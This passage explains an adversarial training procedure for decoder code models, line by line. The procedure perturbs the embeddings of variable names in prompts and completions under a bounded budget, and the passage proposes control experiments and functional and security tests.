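Line 5 perturbs the completions because a decoder uses the earlier part of its answer as input. If only the prompt were perturbed, the same variable would have one vector in the prompt and another in the completion. The target tokens don't change, so the model still has to write `width` after its vector has moved. Keeping the targets fixed makes sense for small perturbations, but once a vector is closer to another name, the correct output is no longer clear. The budget should therefore be less than half the distance to the nearest other name. Line 2 handles larger changes.

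In line 6, the probabilities of tokens before the first difference between the completions cancel out, because the model assigns the same probability to the same token in the same context. The search therefore concentrates on the point where the programs diverge. Gradients in a decoder flow only from later tokens to earlier ones, so a name that occurs only after the last token that counts has a gradient of zero, and line 9 skips it.

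A useful first experiment would compare this method with three controls that use the same data and number of weight updates: no perturbation, random noise of the same size, and separate perturbations for each occurrence with the same total norm. The experiment should then run a new search over real names against each trained model and require the model's completions to pass both functional and security tests.
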